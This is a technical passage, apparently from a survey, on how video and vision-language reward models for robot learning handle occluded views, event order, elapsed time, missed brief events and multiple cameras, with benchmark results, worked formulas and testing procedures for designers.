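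The study covers 27 evaluators: 19 built to judge robots, seven general VLMs and a "decision model" that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The paired test matches each of 347 videos that have a partial or insufficient view to a sufficient view of the same execution. It samples one frame per second and checks whether the evaluator's score moves in the right direction wherever the task state changes between two frames.

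Their measure, Macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for rises and falls, so the two count equally even though rises are far more common. For each direction, F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that the evaluator predicted. A perfect evaluator scores 1, while one that ignores the video and always predicts a rise scores 0.474 across the whole benchmark.

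Of the 26 evaluators that produced a score from a single camera, 24 did worse with the reduced view, 15 of them by at least 0.04. The table shows nine of the 26. The general VLMs scored a whole video at once.

| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 | −0.129 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.389 | 0.294 | −0.095 |
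| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 | −0.068 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.551 | 0.511 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 | −0.029 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |

These modest drops don't necessarily mean that the evaluators handle a worse view well, since an evaluator that ignored the video would show no drop at all. The other evaluator that didn't decline, a version of Large Reward Models, scored below 0.22 on both views. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 26 on sufficient views, was 0.38 short of a perfect score there, so these models made many errors even when the video showed the decisive evidence. An evaluator that used the evidence better could drop further when the view got worse. Almost all of the reduced views were also only partial, so they still showed some of the task.

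The final score for a single execution can change far more than these averages. In one successful execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. The front camera showed every step. The wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and did not show the opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the execution a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. PRIMO-R1, a model trained to judge robot progress, gave 1.00 and 0.33. Most of the models shown for this execution gave much less credit from the wrist camera, but Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave more.

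A score of 0.04 is a poor description of an opener that is in the drawer, though withholding credit for something unseen is defensible. The policy gets the same low reward when the opener isn't in the drawer and when the model can't see whether it is, so the training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from the score.

Liang and colleagues also looked at 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. When they gave general VLMs two consecutive frames and asked whether the task had moved forward or back, six of the seven answered "forward" for 55% to 99% of the changes. When the same models scored all the frames of a video together, they gave almost constant scores and predicted a rise at most 7% of the time. Near-constant scores are more sensible when the frames contain no evidence, but the test counts them as errors because the task was progressing out of sight.

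None of the interfaces in the study could report insufficient evidence. For the general VLMs, this was partly due to the prompts. The two-frame prompt required the model to choose "+1" or "−1" even if the images were ambiguous, and the whole-video prompt required a number from 0 to 100 for every frame. The study therefore tested only forced answers, and it remains unknown whether the VLMs would have recognised the missing evidence if the prompts had allowed them to report it. Either way, a reward in use returns a number even when the camera showed nothing relevant.

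### Hidden success and hidden damage

The drawer execution shows how a robot can lose credit for a success that the camera misses. When the camera misses damage, however, the robot keeps its credit. A reward model can reasonably require visible proof that the opener is in the drawer, since the instruction is to put it there. But some part of the room is always out of view, so if the model also required visible proof that nothing in the room had broken, no execution would earn full credit. In practice, it has to treat unseen surroundings as undamaged.

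This matters once a policy trains on the score. With a reward at the end and $\gamma=0.99$, a careful execution that scores 1 after 100 steps again has a discounted return of about 0.37. A rough one takes 50 steps but breaks a glass. If the glass breaks in view and the model deducts 0.5, the rough execution returns $0.99^{50}\times0.5\approx0.30$, so training favours the careful one. If the glass breaks out of view, the rough execution returns $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$, so training favours it even though the model penalises breakages in view.

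The two failures in the theory match this pattern. When the camera misses a success, the reward is too low, and a policy can reduce this error by putting effort into showing its work to the camera. The reward is too high when the camera misses damage, and a policy can increase that error by doing the rough part of the job behind its own arm.

The pattern has exceptions. The 2017 robot gained credit for a grasp that never happened, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave the drawer execution more credit when the placement was hidden. RRM-Bench-1K measures task progress, not damage to the surroundings, so its results don't test the claim about hidden damage, which rests on the argument above. A designer can check that claim for a particular reward with a paired test.

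### Labelling views and running the paired test

The test needs executions that at least two cameras recorded at the same time. One is the camera that supplies the reward's frames. The others can be added just for the test, so a phone on a tripod is enough.

1. **Choose one requirement at a time.** "The opener is in the drawer" and "no glass is broken" may have different decisive views, and a single rating for the whole video would hide that.
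2. **Record what happened.** Use every camera, and inspect the scene afterwards. Open the drawer, turn the mug over, measure the temperature of the hob. Collect executions that met the requirement and executions that did not.
3. **Rate each view separately.** Show people only that view, without telling them what happened, and ask whether the robot met the requirement, with "cannot tell" as one of the answers. Call a view sufficient if their answers are reliably right, partial if it helps but leaves doubt, and insufficient if they cannot tell or do no better than guessing. Note whether the fact was out of frame, hidden or invisible.
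4. **Score both views of each execution.** Keep the instruction, the frame times and the image size the same, so that only the camera changes.
5. **Compare the averages.** For each view $v$, calculate how far the score separates executions that met the requirement from those that did not:

$$D_v=\bar R_v(\text{met})-\bar R_v(\text{not met})$$

Suppose a designer gets these average scores:

| Execution | Decisive view | Reduced view |
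|---|---|---|
| Opener in the drawer | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Opener not in the drawer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Task done, glass intact | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Task done, glass broken | 0.60 | 0.91 |

For the opener, $D$ falls from 0.60 to 0.02 when the camera misses the decisive state, and the reward for a success drops by 0.55. For the glass, $D$ falls from 0.32 to 0.01, and hiding the damage raises the robot's reward by 0.31. The model uses the evidence when the camera shows it, so the designer should improve the view. If $D$ were already close to zero with the decisive state in view, the problem would be in the model.

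If $D$ is clearly above zero in a view rated insufficient, something else in the video reveals the outcome. For example, the robot might pause after it misses the drawer. The score would then depend on the pause, and a policy could learn to stop pausing.

These rewards are sensitive to perspective, so some of the score change between two cameras may come from the different viewpoint rather than the missing fact. The designer should therefore run the same comparison on pairs in which both views are sufficient. If the average score drops by 0.10 on those pairs and by 0.55 when the opener is hidden, about 0.45 of the drop is due to the missing evidence. Another control keeps the camera fixed and covers the decisive part of a sufficient view with a grey patch. Covering an irrelevant part of the same size then shows how much the patch itself affects the score.

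Several views of one execution are not independent, so the number of executions determines how precise the result is. If the difference between the two views has a standard deviation of 0.25 across executions, 50 executions give a standard error of about 0.035. That is small enough to detect a drop of 0.55 but not one of 0.04.

The paired test cannot be run on a fact that no camera shows, because there is no sufficient view to compare with. As with the force measurements, the designer can still use the results of step 2 to sort executions that look alike, for example by whether they left the hob hot. The average score of those that left it hot measures how much reward the robot can collect while failing the requirement.

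## Replacing frames with video

A reward model needs a sequence of frames to judge how long the lid has been on a pan. A robot might be given this recipe: "Add the stock before the rice, keep the lid on for ten minutes, and never let the pan boil over." The recipe specifies an order of steps, a condition that must last and an event that must never happen, and each requires different evidence from a video.

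Checking the order of two steps requires frames that show both that the steps happened and which came first. *EvOrderBench* (2026), which uses 579 families of events from real videos of people handling objects, labels these two things separately because a few frames can show that both steps happened without showing their order. For example, a frame of an empty pan followed by one of rice in stock shows only that both ingredients went in. A frame of stock without rice would show that the stock went in first. If the steps are $g$ seconds apart and the frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the chance that a frame falls between the steps is $\min(1,g/\Delta)$. With 3 seconds between the steps and a frame every 7.5 seconds, the chance is 40%.

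The pan must stay covered for ten minutes, so a model judging the video has to check both that the lid stays on and that enough time passes. Some video models take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames from a recording of any length. Eight frames of a covered pan can look the same whether the recording lasts five minutes or ten, so such a model can't tell how long the pan was covered unless it also receives each frame's timestamp.

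The ban on boiling over is the hardest to confirm. One frame of foam running down the pan is enough to show a breach, but the pan could also boil over between frames. A late frame can still show the stain that a boil-over leaves on the hob, whereas a tea towel that hangs over the flame for a second may leave no mark.

### Tests of order

*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, November 2024) was an early test of whether VLMs could judge such tasks. It contains over 4,000 videos in eight levels, from a single action such as opening a drawer to eight actions in a row. Most show a simulated home, more than 900 show the real world and 53 come from the game Minecraft. The model scores how well a video matches each of several descriptions, and the description with the highest score counts as its answer. In the permutation problems, the videos contain the same actions in different orders.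 In one video, a person might put a fork in a sink, turn the water on and take the fork out. In another, they might take the fork out, put it back and then turn the water on.

CLIP averaged the vectors of 32 frames, so it could not detect their order. ViCLIP, a small video model, received eight frames. On the permutation problems, both scored barely higher than a baseline that always picks the most common answer. GPT-4o received 16 frames, described them and compared its own summary with the descriptions. Its score began to drop after four actions and was about half its initial value at eight. With eight actions, it had only two frames per action, so the drop may partly reflect missing evidence rather than confusion about order.

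CLIP did much better on the general problems, where the descriptions also differ in their actions or objects, so recognising a banana, for example, is often enough to choose between them. Because success on long tasks can come from recognising objects, a designer who wants to know whether a reward responds to order needs recordings of the same steps in different orders.

Newer models make some use of frame order, but not consistently. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Intern and Gemma families on 1,000 questions about brief events. With the frames in order, they answered 27%, 18% and 24% correctly. Shuffling the frames lowered these figures by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. On 300 of the questions, removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered accuracy by 15.0, 7.7 and 10.7 points. The models relied more on whether an event was visible than on where it came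 in the sequence, although some of the questions didn't depend on order.

A video VLM receives a position number with each frame, so it can also get the order of events from the numbers instead of the pictures. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reversed videos so that the pictures and the position numbers disagreed. Qwen3-VL mostly relied on the pictures and reported the reversed event 2.4 times as often as chance, while another model relied on the numbers. The pictures and numbers agree in ordinary use, so both models could pass the same test for different reasons. The study also found a bias towards the usual direction of events, which could lead a reward model to judge that a robot had followed a recipe in the usual order when it had done the steps in reverse.

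Missing evidence makes this worse. In *EvOrderBench*, the correct answer is "unclear" when the frames don't establish the order of the two actions. The open models tested mostly gave that answer only when the frames showed neither action. When at least one was visible, most of them chose an order.

### Elapsed time as a substitute for progress

Like ReWiND, many video rewards learn from successful demonstrations, where progress and elapsed time advance together, and use $t/T$ as the label for frame $t$ of $T$. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that this label always rises, even when the robot stalls or undoes part of its work. Over any stretch of $H$ frames, the label changes by

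$$\frac{t+H}{T}-\frac{t}{T}=\frac{H}{T}$$

In a 300-frame recording of a robot folding a towel, every ten-frame action gets the same credit of about 0.033, including one where the towel slips out of the gripper.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found that in demonstrations of two repetitive tasks, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions correctly 89% and 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as always guessing the most common number. The demonstrations contained almost no idle stretches, so training never penalised a model for relying on time. Policies trained on them overestimated their progress after an idle stretch. The study concerns policies, but a reward model trained on the same recordings could also learn to rely on time.

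The method in *UR-VC* finds similar-looking frames in other demonstrations and averages their labels, so a towel that has slipped back to an earlier state can get an earlier label. *RynnValue* (2026) takes frames at irregular intervals and shuffles them. It also keeps the model from extrapolating from its own previous scores, which can produce smooth curves that don't show setbacks and failures.

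### Shuffled frames and value-order correlation

The best-known remedy, Generative Value Learning (GVL), needs no training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, and Tian and colleagues later tested it on collisions. GVL gives a VLM all the frames of a video and asks for a completion percentage for each. When the frames were in order, Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to give steadily rising percentages for every video, whether or not the robot succeeded. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames so that the model had to judge progress from what each one showed. They left the first frame in place as an anchor, because many videos are just as plausible backwards. For example, a video of a drawer opening looks much like a reversed video of a drawer closing.

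GVL shuffles a video's frames so that the model can't guess progress from a frame's position, but this also prevents it from telling whether the salt or the pepper went into the pan first. GVL can still help detect a setback that is visible in a frame, such as a towel back on the floor.

To evaluate the method on a large scale, Ma and colleagues also introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which has become the usual metric for progress models. It is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in an expert video. For $n$ frames without tied scores,

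$$\text{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s position in the video and its rank by score. A score that rises with every frame gets 1, and one that falls with every frame gets −1. Shuffled GVL averaged 0.74 on one large set of robot demonstrations, while asking the same VLM about one frame at a time gave −0.08.

The metric assumes that progress never falls. Suppose a robot shelves books and knocks the shelf over just before the last of five frames. A model that scores the frames 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a VOC of 0.4. A model that misses the accident and scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gets a perfect 1. Expert videos rarely contain such accidents, so they seldom test whether a model would detect one. Ma and colleagues ran into this problem when they didn't shuffle the frames. VOC was higher, but its distribution was largely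 the same for successes and failures.

*RoboValue* (2026) proposes a stricter version, Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful video forwards and then backwards while the playback time keeps increasing. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the metric averages the results for the two halves. A model whose scores depend only on elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which average to 0. A designer can run a similar check by repeating one frame for ten seconds in the middle of a recording. If the score keeps rising during the pause, it depends on time.

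Reversed footage can look very different from a real setback, a limitation that Liang and colleagues note for training data. For example, it can show a cup floating up from the table into the gripper, whereas a cup that is really dropped falls.

### Lost progress in RRM-Bench-1K

RRM-Bench-1K, whose paired camera views showed what happens when a view misses the decisive state, also tests directly for lost progress. Its reference labels follow the task state, so they drop when the robot undoes something it had achieved or when an attempt fails. Liang and colleagues sampled one frame per second and found 17,381 changes in the task state, 1,702 of which were drops.

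The comparison also includes a control that reads only the clock. It gets a perfect VOC of 1.000, higher than any of the reward models, but never predicts a fall. The table compares VOC with recall, the share of real falls that a model detects, and precision, the share of its predicted falls that are real. Guessing falls at random would give a precision of about 0.098.

| Evaluator | VOC | Recall of falls | Precision on falls |
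|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | none predicted |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.929 | 0.237 | 0.697 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.472 | 0.172 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.898 | 0.244 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sequence | 0.891 | 0.196 | 0.688 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.263 | 0.181 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.044 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, shuffled (GVL) | 0.788 | 0.422 | 0.167 |
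| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.443 | 0.160 |

RoboReward-4B has a VOC of 0.807 but detects only 4.4% of falls. It is built to grade a finished execution, so Liang and colleagues got its curve by having it grade successively longer parts of each recording. Its output stayed the same on 73% of changes in the task because its five possible grades are too coarse to register them. It is still useful for choosing among finished recordings. Of the tenth with its highest final scores, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

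Most models built for robots have the opposite problem and predict drops in progress too often. When the task had actually advanced, the median one of these models predicted a drop a quarter of the time. A policy trained on such a score would often lose reward for doing the right thing.

With the frames in order, Gemini 3.8 Flash misses four out of five falls. Shuffling them more than doubles recall, as intended, but lowers precision from 0.688 to 0.167, so about five in six predicted falls are false.

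GPT-6.1 Sol shows a similar trade-off between the whole-video prompt (the sequence test) and the two-frame prompt (the pair test). With pairs, its recall was 0.355 and its precision 0.326, so for every 100 real falls it detected about 36 and raised about 73 false alarms. With sequences, it detected about 24 and raised about 9 false alarms. The longer context seems to make the model report fewer changes, both spurious and real, although the output format also differed between the tests.

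How often the models catch a fall also varies with its cause. Liang and colleagues attribute 863 falls to the end of a failed attempt, 704 to a drop or a failed release and 66 to the loss of something the robot had already achieved. VLMs that received whole sequences caught 12% to 39% of the drops and failed releases. Of the 66 losses, Robometer caught 55% and one version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 caught 68%, while RoboReward caught none. These losses come from only seven executions, so the percentages could change a lot with more recordings. In one execution, the robot knocks over a shelf of books after 19.6 seconds. The scores from five of the nine models shown dropped to 0.05 or below, but those from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before the accident.

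### Wrong destinations credited as progress

Another 54 falls happened because the robot put an object in the wrong place. The execution looks like a success until then, since the robot picks up the object, carries it and lets go. Once the object is in the wrong place, the reference falls, cancelling the earlier credit.

General VLMs detected 4% to 35% of these falls with pairs and 0% to 6% (at most three of the 54) with sequences. None predicted a fall after a wrong placement much more often than it predicted falls in general, although the same models clearly reacted to drops. Robometer and VLAC-2B did better on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half.

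More frames are unlikely to help the model detect that an object is in the wrong place, because the last frame already shows where the object is. The model has to compare that place with the one in the instruction. The pair test may make this harder, since it encourages the model to look for movement. A separate question about the final image, such as "Is the cup on the left tray?", checks the requirement directly.

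These executions belong to a group of recordings that also includes wrong objects and steps done before their prerequisites. On that group, 19 of 26 evaluators had a lower Macro-F1 than a predictor that always answers "rising". There is no separate figure for order, so we can't tell from this result how current models would handle the stock and the rice.

### Mistakes followed by recovery

Wang, Niu and colleagues released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles with *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026). All of the recordings end in success, but 263 contain mistakes such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, and the frames where each mistake occurs are labelled. The target progress score falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards. The size of the fall is a convention, because the score can't fall faster than it was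 rising before the mistake.

Wang and colleagues trained their own model on these labels to predict a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. A bottle in the gripper can look the same before and after scanning, so the model may assign high probabilities to both 30% and 60%. Averaging the two would give 45%, which fits neither stage, so the model outputs the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain a mistake, this rule gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 using the median of the model's predictions. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and ranked the moments of a recording by progress slightly more accurately.

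The results suggest that a model can learn to track setbacks when it has labelled examples from the same task. But mistakes make up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle data, so the average error mostly reflects ordinary progress. None of the measures counts how many mistakes lowered the score.

### Events that fall between frames

Before a model can react to an event, a frame has to show it. Suppose a reward model receives $n$ evenly spaced frames from an execution of $T$ seconds, and an event lasting $d$ seconds is equally likely to happen at any time. The chance that at least one frame shows it is

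$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{nd}{T}\right)$$

Eight frames from a 60-second execution show a half-second event with probability $8\times0.5/60=1/15$. With thirty frames the probability is $1/4$, and it takes 120 frames to guarantee showing the event. If a task depends on two such events and the gap between them varies, eight frames show both in about one in 225 executions, and thirty frames in about one in 16.

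This also weakens any penalty. If the reward deducts 0.5 when it detects the pan boiling over, but has only a one-in-fifteen chance of receiving a frame that shows it, the average deduction for boiling over is about 0.033. Training then discourages boiling over much less than the designer intended.

Longer mistakes are easier to catch. The mistakes in Wang and colleagues' bottle recordings lasted 1.8 seconds on average. In a one-minute video, eight frames would show a mistake of that length about 24% of the time, and thirty frames would show it about 92% of the time.

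Even a frame that shows an event may not be enough to identify it. A hand opening a tap looks much the same as one closing it, and a light touch can look like a near miss. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a video reward model that explains each change before scoring it. They reviewed 100 executions from their training experiments with several reward models and assigned each failure a main cause. With their own model, missed contacts and changes of state accounted for 34% of failures. Some of these events fell between two queries, while others were too subtle or were hidden by the gripper. The share was 14% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro, but these models falsely reported success more often, so their lower shares don't show that they missed fewer brief events.

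### Events too far apart for the window

A model that scores the robot while it works often receives only the most recent frames. If two related events are further apart than this window, no single input contains both. In the salt and pepper example, if the robot puts each shaker back and waits long enough between them, either order produces the same windows in a different sequence. The scores then add up to the same total, as they did with reordered frames.

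Spreading the frames out makes the window longer but leaves larger gaps. With $n$ frames that are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the window reaches back $(n-1)\Delta$ seconds and catches an event of length $d$ inside it with a probability of $d/\Delta$, as long as $\Delta$ is at least $d$. Multiplying the two gives

$$(n-1)\Delta\times\frac{d}{\Delta}=(n-1)d$$

With eight frames spaced evenly at least half a second apart, the length of the window multiplied by the share of half-second events caught is 3.5 seconds, whatever the spacing. A 3.5-second window therefore catches every such event, while a 35-second window catches a tenth of them. Improving both coverage and detection requires more frames or some form of memory.

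Wang and colleagues compared these options on the parcel task. With four frames covering the last 0.1 seconds, the average error was 1.49 percentage points. Spreading the four frames over one second reduced it to 1.20, and over three seconds to 1.14. A recurrent memory, which the model updates with every new frame, reduced it to 1.10. Only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, so the gain came from recognising the stage of the task rather than noticing errors.

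SOLE-R1 receives the first frame, a window of recent frames and its own previous score. The first frame helps it detect changes to the scene, and the previous score carries some of the history forward, but a single number can't record all of it. In the example with two cloths, the task is half done after the robot wipes the board with either the blue cloth or the green one. If both cases get a score of 50, the model can't determine from the score which cloth the robot should use next.

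Another approach supplies the order of the steps from outside the model. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) split an expert's solution to a small grid game into 20 stages. CLIP compares the current image with two examples from each stage, and later stages earn more reward. Policies trained this way almost always succeeded at fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, while those trained with the plain CLIP reward for the final goal learned nothing useful. The game enforces the order, because the door is locked until the agent has the key. The reward still scores one image at a time, so it could not detect a wrong order that left the scene looking the same. A simulated humanoid also failed to learn to stand up with this method, partly because some irrelevant poses looked like the right ones.

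### What video makes judgeable

Video can reveal many failures that a single frame cannot, but only if the model receives the frames that show them. The table lists what each requirement needs and how current models perform.

| Requirement | What a video must show | Evidence on current models |
|---|---|---|
| One step comes before another | Both steps, or a state that occurs only between them | Most open models in *EvOrderBench* choose an order even when the frames don't establish it |
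| A condition stays met | No gap long enough for a lapse that leaves no trace | The two best results for lost achievements in RRM-Bench-1K are 55% and 68%, from seven executions |
| A condition lasts a set time | The condition, together with the time of each frame | The general VLMs in RRM-Bench-1K received no times |
| A visible accident never happens | No gap longer than the accident, unless it leaves a mark | VLMs with whole sequences caught 12% to 39% of falls after drops and failed releases |
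| An object ends up in the named place | One clear frame at the end | VLMs caught at most 35% of falls after wrong placements |

For the recipe, a designer could record video at two frames per second, attach the time to each frame and ask the VLM separately whether the pan contains stock, whether it contains rice and whether the lid is on. A program can then use the answers to check the order and the ten minutes. This avoids relying on the VLM to judge time, although a wrong answer about the lid would still affect the reward. The boil-over needs its own check, because foam could rise and subside in less than half a second, or spill down the side of the pan facing away from the camera.

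## Adding cameras

A second camera on the far side of the hob would show the foam running down the back of the pan. The designer has to decide where to put each extra camera, then whether to score the views separately and combine the scores or give all the views to one model together.

### Where to put them

The most useful viewpoint depends on the task. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the SafeStage team) trained a simulated humanoid with a task reward plus guidance from a video VLM. They placed four cameras around it, 90° apart, and trained it with each camera alone and with a camera picked at random for each recorded execution. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000.

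| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit (hard version) | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Running went best with the 180° camera. Sitting went better with the two side cameras, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair. The group reports that going from one view to four added 96 to 98 points on these tasks, which matches the gap between the four-view mix and the 90° camera alone. Compared with the best single camera for each task, the random mix scored 77 points higher on Slide, 33 higher on sitting and 126 lower on running. Each average comes from three training runs, and most have a standard deviation above 100 points. If these differences are real, adding three cameras protects a designer against choosing a bad viewpoint but may add little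 if the designer already knows the best one.

Cameras mounted on the robot also differ in how much they show. Zoppellari, Becattini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities*, trained progress predictors on recordings of a two-armed robot with one camera on its head and one on each arm. The predictors take no written instruction. Their average error was 6.2 percentage points with the head camera alone, 9.4 and 10.0 with each arm camera alone, and 4.9 with all three. On one of the six tasks, pushing a chair, the head camera alone did better than all three (5.4 against 6.3).

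The labels in that study rise steadily with time, so a model can do well on a whole video by counting frames. When the predictors received only the last quarter of each action, the error rose to 28.4 points with the head camera alone and to 6.8 with all three cameras. Training on random segments reduced these errors to 6.4 and 4.8. Much of the apparent advantage of three cameras on the last quarter therefore came from how the single-camera model was trained.

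### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine several views is to score each one and take the mean. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, did this with six fixed cameras and a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a red cube. At every step, a CLIP-style model compares each camera's picture with a short prompt for the current stage, such as "a robot gripper lifting a red cube between its fingers". The reward is

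$$r=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{v=1}^{6} r_v$$

where $r_v$ is the score from camera $v$. The six scores can differ substantially at the same moment, partly because the gripper hides the cube from some cameras. In the two executions that the group plotted, the mean was smoother than the score from a single wide view.

How much smoother depends on how far the cameras share their errors. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $V$ scores has a standard deviation of

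$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{V}}$$

With six cameras and independent errors, this is $0.41\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is $0.76\sigma$, and adding more cameras cannot bring it below $0.71\sigma$. Some correlation is likely, since the same model scores similar pictures of the same cube.

A smoother reward should make learning easier, but the RMTL experiments don't isolate that effect. The only single-camera run Ateş and colleagues describe used one prompt for the whole task, and policies trained on that prompt also failed with six cameras. Most of the improvement came from splitting the task into three prompts.

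Averaging works badly when one camera shows something that the others miss. Suppose one of six cameras shows a broken glass and its view scores 0, while the other five show a mug in the sink and score 1. The mean is $5/6\approx0.83$. With a reward at the end and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that breaks the glass makes up for the lower score by finishing 19 steps sooner. Six more cameras aimed at the sink would raise the mean to 0.92, so adding views of the task reduces the penalty for breaking the glass. The mean also doesn't show whether one camera scored very low or all of them scored slightly low, because six scores of about 0.83 have the same mean as five scores of 1 and one of 0.

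Taking the minimum score across cameras preserves the warning, since the lowest score is 0, but it penalizes the robot whenever any view is blocked. If each camera independently has a 10% chance of being blocked in each frame, at least one of six is blocked in $1-0.9^6\approx47\%$ of frames. A policy could raise its reward by keeping the arm from blocking any of the cameras, even if that slowed the task, which would be a case of overjustification.

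The mean and the minimum both cause problems because they use one score for both task completion and damage. One clear view is enough to show that the mug is in the sink or that something is damaged, even if the other cameras are blocked or pointing elsewhere. A designer can therefore ask about completion and damage separately and accept a clear "yes" to either question from any camera. This produces more false alarms. If each camera wrongly reports damage in 5% of executions, independently of the others, at least one of six cameras will do so in 26% of executions.

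The random camera in MVR dilutes a warning in a similar way. Luo and colleagues do not score every step from images. They fit a function $f$ of the simulator's state so that, for two recorded stretches of behaviour $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}'$,

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\bar f(\mathbf{s})-\bar f(\mathbf{s}')\big)\approx\operatorname{sigmoid}(\psi-\psi')$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the stretch, $\psi$ and $\psi'$ measure how well the two videos match the instruction, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If only one of the four cameras shows the broken glass, about three quarters of the videos of such executions don't show it, so $f$ learns a weaker penalty. If the simulator's state doesn't record the glass, $f$ cannot learn to penalise the breakage itself.

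Even for measuring progress on the task itself, averaging scores across cameras can be worse than using the best camera alone. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model Robometer on 30 executions of a simulated cube-picking task. Scores from the best of five cameras had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with scores from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view does not reliably help. On a peg-insertion task, it gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

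### Reading the views together

A model that receives all the views at once can use one view to interpret another. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their reward model synchronised images from the robot's wrist and from outside. They tested it on 180 recordings of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 151 outcomes correctly (83.9%) with one view and 167 (92.8%) with several. They attribute the gain to moments when one view is blocked, such as when the robot's hand covers the block it is stacking, but another camera still shows the result.

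AnyviewMeter starts from Robometer, retrains a small part of it for each task and adds information about where the cameras are. The model divides each image into an 8×8 grid. If the designer has calibrated the cameras, so that their positions, directions and lens properties are known, each cell can be matched to a line of sight through the room. Six numbers describe that line: its direction $\mathbf{d}$ and its moment $\mathbf{m}=\mathbf{c}\times\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the camera's position. The model adds these numbers to the features it extracts from the cell. It also uses them in its attention calculation, which determines how much each part of the input draws on every other part.

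The six numbers make it possible to check whether two cells could show the same point. For lines $i$ and $j$, the quantity

$$\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}_j+\mathbf{m}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

is zero exactly when the lines meet or are parallel. Suppose one camera is at the origin and a cell's line runs along the x-axis, so $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0,0)$ and $\mathbf{m}_1=(0,0,0)$. A second camera at $(1,-1,0)$ has a line running along the y-axis, so $\mathbf{d}_2=(0,1,0)$ and $\mathbf{m}_2=(0,0,1)$. The result is 0, and the lines do meet, at $(1,0,0)$. If someone raises the second camera by 20 cm, $\mathbf{m}_2$ becomes $(-0.2,0,1)$ and the result is −0.2, so the two cells cannot show the same point. A zero proves less, because an object may block one of the lines before they meet. The attention calculation includes a term based on this quantity, although training can reshape it.

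Tu and colleagues also changed which frames can draw on each other. They input the frames in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, where A and B are the cameras and the numbers are moments in time. In the original Robometer, each part of the input can draw only on what came before it, so B1 could draw on A1 but not the reverse. In AnyviewMeter, frames from the same moment can all draw on each other, but not on frames from later moments. A frame also cannot draw on its own progress estimate, which encourages the model to use the other camera.

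They tested the model on four simulated tasks, using cameras at many positions. The table shows the average error in predicted progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the test cameras furthest to the side. The first two columns are for versions of Robometer retrained on single views of the same task.

| Task | One camera | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.0989 | 0.1014 | 0.0335 |
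| Pushing a cube | 0.1633 | 0.1111 | 0.0430 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.1352 | 0.1428 | 0.0451 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.1117 | 0.0762 | 0.0314 |

Averaging in a second camera's prediction did not reduce the error on picking up a cube, although it put the moments of the execution in a somewhat better order. Across all tasks and camera positions, processing the views together reduced the error by 41 to 69% compared with averaging.

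One of the two cameras was always in the same standard position. The comparison with averaging is still fair, because both methods used that camera. But the gain over a single camera includes any benefit from the standard view, and the test does not measure how well the model would combine two cameras in unfamiliar positions.

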